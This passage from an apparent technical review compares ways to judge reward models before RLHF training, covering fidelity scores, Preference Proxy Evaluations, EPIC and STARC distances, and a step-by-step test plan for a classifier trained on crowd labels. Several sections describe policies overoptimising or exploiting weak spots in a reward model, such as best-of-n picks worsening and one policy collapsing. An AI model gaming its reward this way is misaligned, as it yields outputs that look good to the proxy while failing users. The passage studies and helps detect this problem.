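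The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.1% and 74.7%). But RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When Lai and colleagues used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Across all seven reward models used in training, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's later performance, and the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. A correlation of 0.95 among seven models is very unlikely if there is no relationship, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.68 to 0.99. The interval for label accuracy runs from −0.53 to 0.88, so the two overlap.

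The choice of reward models is a bigger problem than chance. The low correlation for label accuracy depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score, too small a difference to matter with six models. Lai and colleagues trained two of those six to raise the fidelity score, and these two produced the best policies. If they are removed too, the order reverses, with 0.92 for label accuracy and 0.42 for fidelity. Four models are too few to show which measure predicts better, but the reversal shows how much the headline result depends on three of the seven.

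A more direct comparison supports the idea better. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of the same reward model on the same data, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other for correct verdicts with sound reasons. At the smaller size, the two versions had nearly the same label accuracy (72.9% and 73.1%), but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7 across eight tests. At the larger size, the policies averaged 59.4 and 61.7. Better reasons seem to help, even if the correlation of 0.95 is too high.

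The fidelity score doesn't apply to an ordinary reward classifier, which outputs a number without an explanation. The nearest equivalent is to change one feature at a time, such as length or formatting, and check whether the classifier's score changes when it shouldn't.

### Twelve measures and one training experiment

The experiment with human votes in the previous section was part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a larger project in which Frick and colleagues compared 12 measures of reward models.

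Seven of the measures use 16,038 preferences from 6,120 people who compared answers from 20 language models. One is accuracy on pairs of answers. The other six use the reward model to judge the 20 language models. They include the Brier score and two rank correlations between the reward model's ranking of the language models and the users' ranking.

The other five measures use 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each answered 32 times by the same language model. Two are accuracy and AUROC. The other three describe a best-of-n curve up to $n = 32$: its highest point, its end point and how far it falls short of perfect selection. The curves showed that many reward models overoptimised on programming problems, so they chose worse answers when they had more to choose from.

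Plain accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of users' ratings of the nine trained policies, at 0.77. The two rank correlations had almost no predictive value. A likely reason is that mistakes on individual answers affect training but cancel out in a ranking of 20 models, which averages over thousands of answers. Of the five correctness measures, AUROC predicted the ratings best.

The correlation rose by 0.03, to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. But with nine reward models, such a small improvement could easily be luck. DPO also gave these policies little chance to exploit weak areas, which may explain why the best-of-n measures predicted less well than accuracy. Frick and colleagues note that these measures could be more useful with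 algorithms that carry a higher risk of overoptimisation.

There was also little variation to predict. The best and worst of the nine policies differed by 44 rating points, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing a learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading because very different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, such as adding a bonus for approaching a goal and a matching penalty for moving away from it.

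Their distance, called EPIC, removes these differences in two steps. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the first step replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards, and $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly chosen states and actions. This cancels any potential shaping. If $\gamma = 0$, as when a language model writes one output per prompt and the episode ends, the step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 if the rewards always rise and fall together in proportion, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

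Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze. They included four learned rewards and a trick reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. For each reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward, measured on random movements and on a mixture of random and expert movements, and the true return of a policy trained on it.

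| Reward | Distance, random movements | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

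Rewards with a small EPIC distance from the true reward generally produced good policies. When the distance was measured on random movements, however, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, because random movements rarely reach the remote spot. Like accuracy, EPIC does not measure how a reward scores behaviour missing from the test data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that EPIC doesn't limit the worst-case loss under their definition, and propose distances that do. In their experiments, these distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC did. Calculating these distances depends on how actions change the environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) offers another distance with a similar guarantee.

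All these distances compare the classifier with a second reward function. In a benchmark, that can be the true reward, which the developer of a real reward classifier doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in trained on a large human dataset. The classifier's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. But that last distance is also unknown, and a developer with a good stand-in could use it as the reward instead of the classifier.

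The table summarises how well the alternatives predicted results. The correlations come from different experiments, so they can't be compared directly.

| Measure | What it needs | Reward models tested | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on users' preferences | Human comparisons | 9 | 0.77 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Comparisons and ten policy outputs per prompt | 13 for each of 4 policies | −0.18 to 0.39 |
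| Fidelity score | Written reasons and a strong language model as judge | 7 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Reward variance | Several policy outputs per prompt, no labels | 6 in each of 5 experiments | 0.26 to 0.83 |
| EPIC distance | The true reward | 4 learned, 1 designed to mislead | Not reported |

### A test plan for a classifier trained on crowd labels

Suppose a developer has 2,000 crowd labels that mark single replies as good or bad, trains a classifier on 1,600 of them, and measures 85% accuracy on the other 400, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The plan below tests whether that classifier is worth using as a reward. Each judgement in the plan should come from a careful rater or a majority of several crowd workers, and none of them should know which policy wrote a reply. The margins assume independent judgements.

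| Step | New judgements | Precision | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label fresh replies from the policy, and report errors by class | 500 | ±3.5 points on an accuracy of 80% | Experiments |
| 2. Label the highest-scoring replies | 200 | ±5.5 points on a precision of 80% | Robot experiments; mostly reasoning for text |
| 3. Measure reward variance | 0 | About ±11% | Small experiments |
| 4. Draw a best-of-n curve | 900 | ±5.5 points on a win rate of 60% | Mixed evidence |
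| 5. Run a short training trial | 600 | ±5.5 points on a win rate of 60% | Direct measurement, but only of early training |
| 6. Relabel the trial's replies | 300 | Detects a rise of about 8 points in false positives | Experiments |

For each of 500 training prompts, the developer samples eight fresh replies from the policy and has a randomly chosen one labelled. This step is among the best supported. In all five of Razin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the policy's own outputs predicted the gain better than accuracy on other outputs did, and Shang and colleagues found the training prompts more informative than a public benchmark.

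If 30% of the replies are good, the sample contains about 150 good replies and 350 bad ones. A true positive rate of 90% would then have a margin of error of 4.8 points, and a false positive rate of 10% would have one of 3.1 points. The developer can also count how many bad replies score above the average for their prompt, because training will encourage those. This check follows from Shang and colleagues' theory, but their experiments didn't test it.

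The same labels give a rough forecast of the gain. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of $\beta$, the gain in true quality is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big(q(y),\,w(y)\big), \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{r(y')/\beta}\big]},$$

an expression that *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses to compare the results of training on two rewards. In other words, a reward is useful if the replies it favours are the good ones. Suppose the classifier accepts 135 of the good replies and 35 of the bad ones, and the penalty makes each accepted reply count ten times as much as a rejected one. If all the prompts are pooled, the forecast is that 67% of replies will be good, up from 30%, with a margin of about 6 points. The forecast is only theoretical, and it becomes unreliable if a few replies carry most of the weight.

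Errors among the highest-scoring replies matter most, but a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 replies from the top 5%. The developer should score all 4,000 replies, label the top 200 and report the results for that band separately. If 1% of replies in that band share a serious fault, 200 labelled replies have an 87% chance of including at least one with the fault. Singh and colleagues' robots improved when people checked the highest-scoring images, but the figure of 200 labels for text is a guess.

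The developer can calculate reward variance without labels, from the eight scores for each prompt. The margin of about 11% assumes that the variance differs between prompts by about as much as its average. Low variance suggests that learning will be slow if the algorithm doesn't rescale the rewards, but high variance isn't a sign of quality.

To plot a **best-of-n curve**, the developer samples 64 replies to each of 300 prompts and picks the one the classifier scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Raters compare each pick with a random reply to the same prompt. If the win rate falls between $n = 16$ and $n = 64$, the classifier is probably overrating some bad replies. To confirm a fall, raters can compare the $n = 16$ and $n = 64$ picks directly. The two picks will be the same reply on about a quarter of the prompts, which leaves about 225 pairs to judge.

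The reward model with the highest best-of-16 score in Malik and colleagues' study barely improved the policy in PPO, so a good best-of-n curve isn't enough to approve the classifier.

In the **training trial**, the developer runs the first tenth of the planned training three times, then three more times with the scores shuffled among the replies as a control. Raters compare 300 replies from the trained policies with replies from the starting policy, and another 300 with replies from the control. Three runs are too few to measure the variation between runs precisely, but they can reveal a severe failure like the one InternLM2-1.8B caused.

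Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can fail such a trial because the algorithm didn't manage to optimise it. The developer can check for this by seeing whether the training reward rose. A bad reward can also pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly chooses A, and the mistake shows up only when A is no longer available. A short trial can also end before overoptimisation begins, which happened after about 450 iterations in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

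**Relabelling.** The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a trained policy only with the reward model that trained it. So raters label 300 replies from the trained policies as good or bad, and the developer repeats the calculations from the first step. If 60% of the replies are now good, the 120 bad ones are enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. Mahmoud and colleagues saw larger increases with their weaker verifier. The developer can then add the new labels to the training data for the next version of the classifier.

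The whole plan takes 2,500 judgements, more than the original dataset did. A developer who can collect only 600 should use 300 to compare the trial's replies with the starting policy's, because the trial is the only step that measures usefulness directly, and the other 300 for relabelling.
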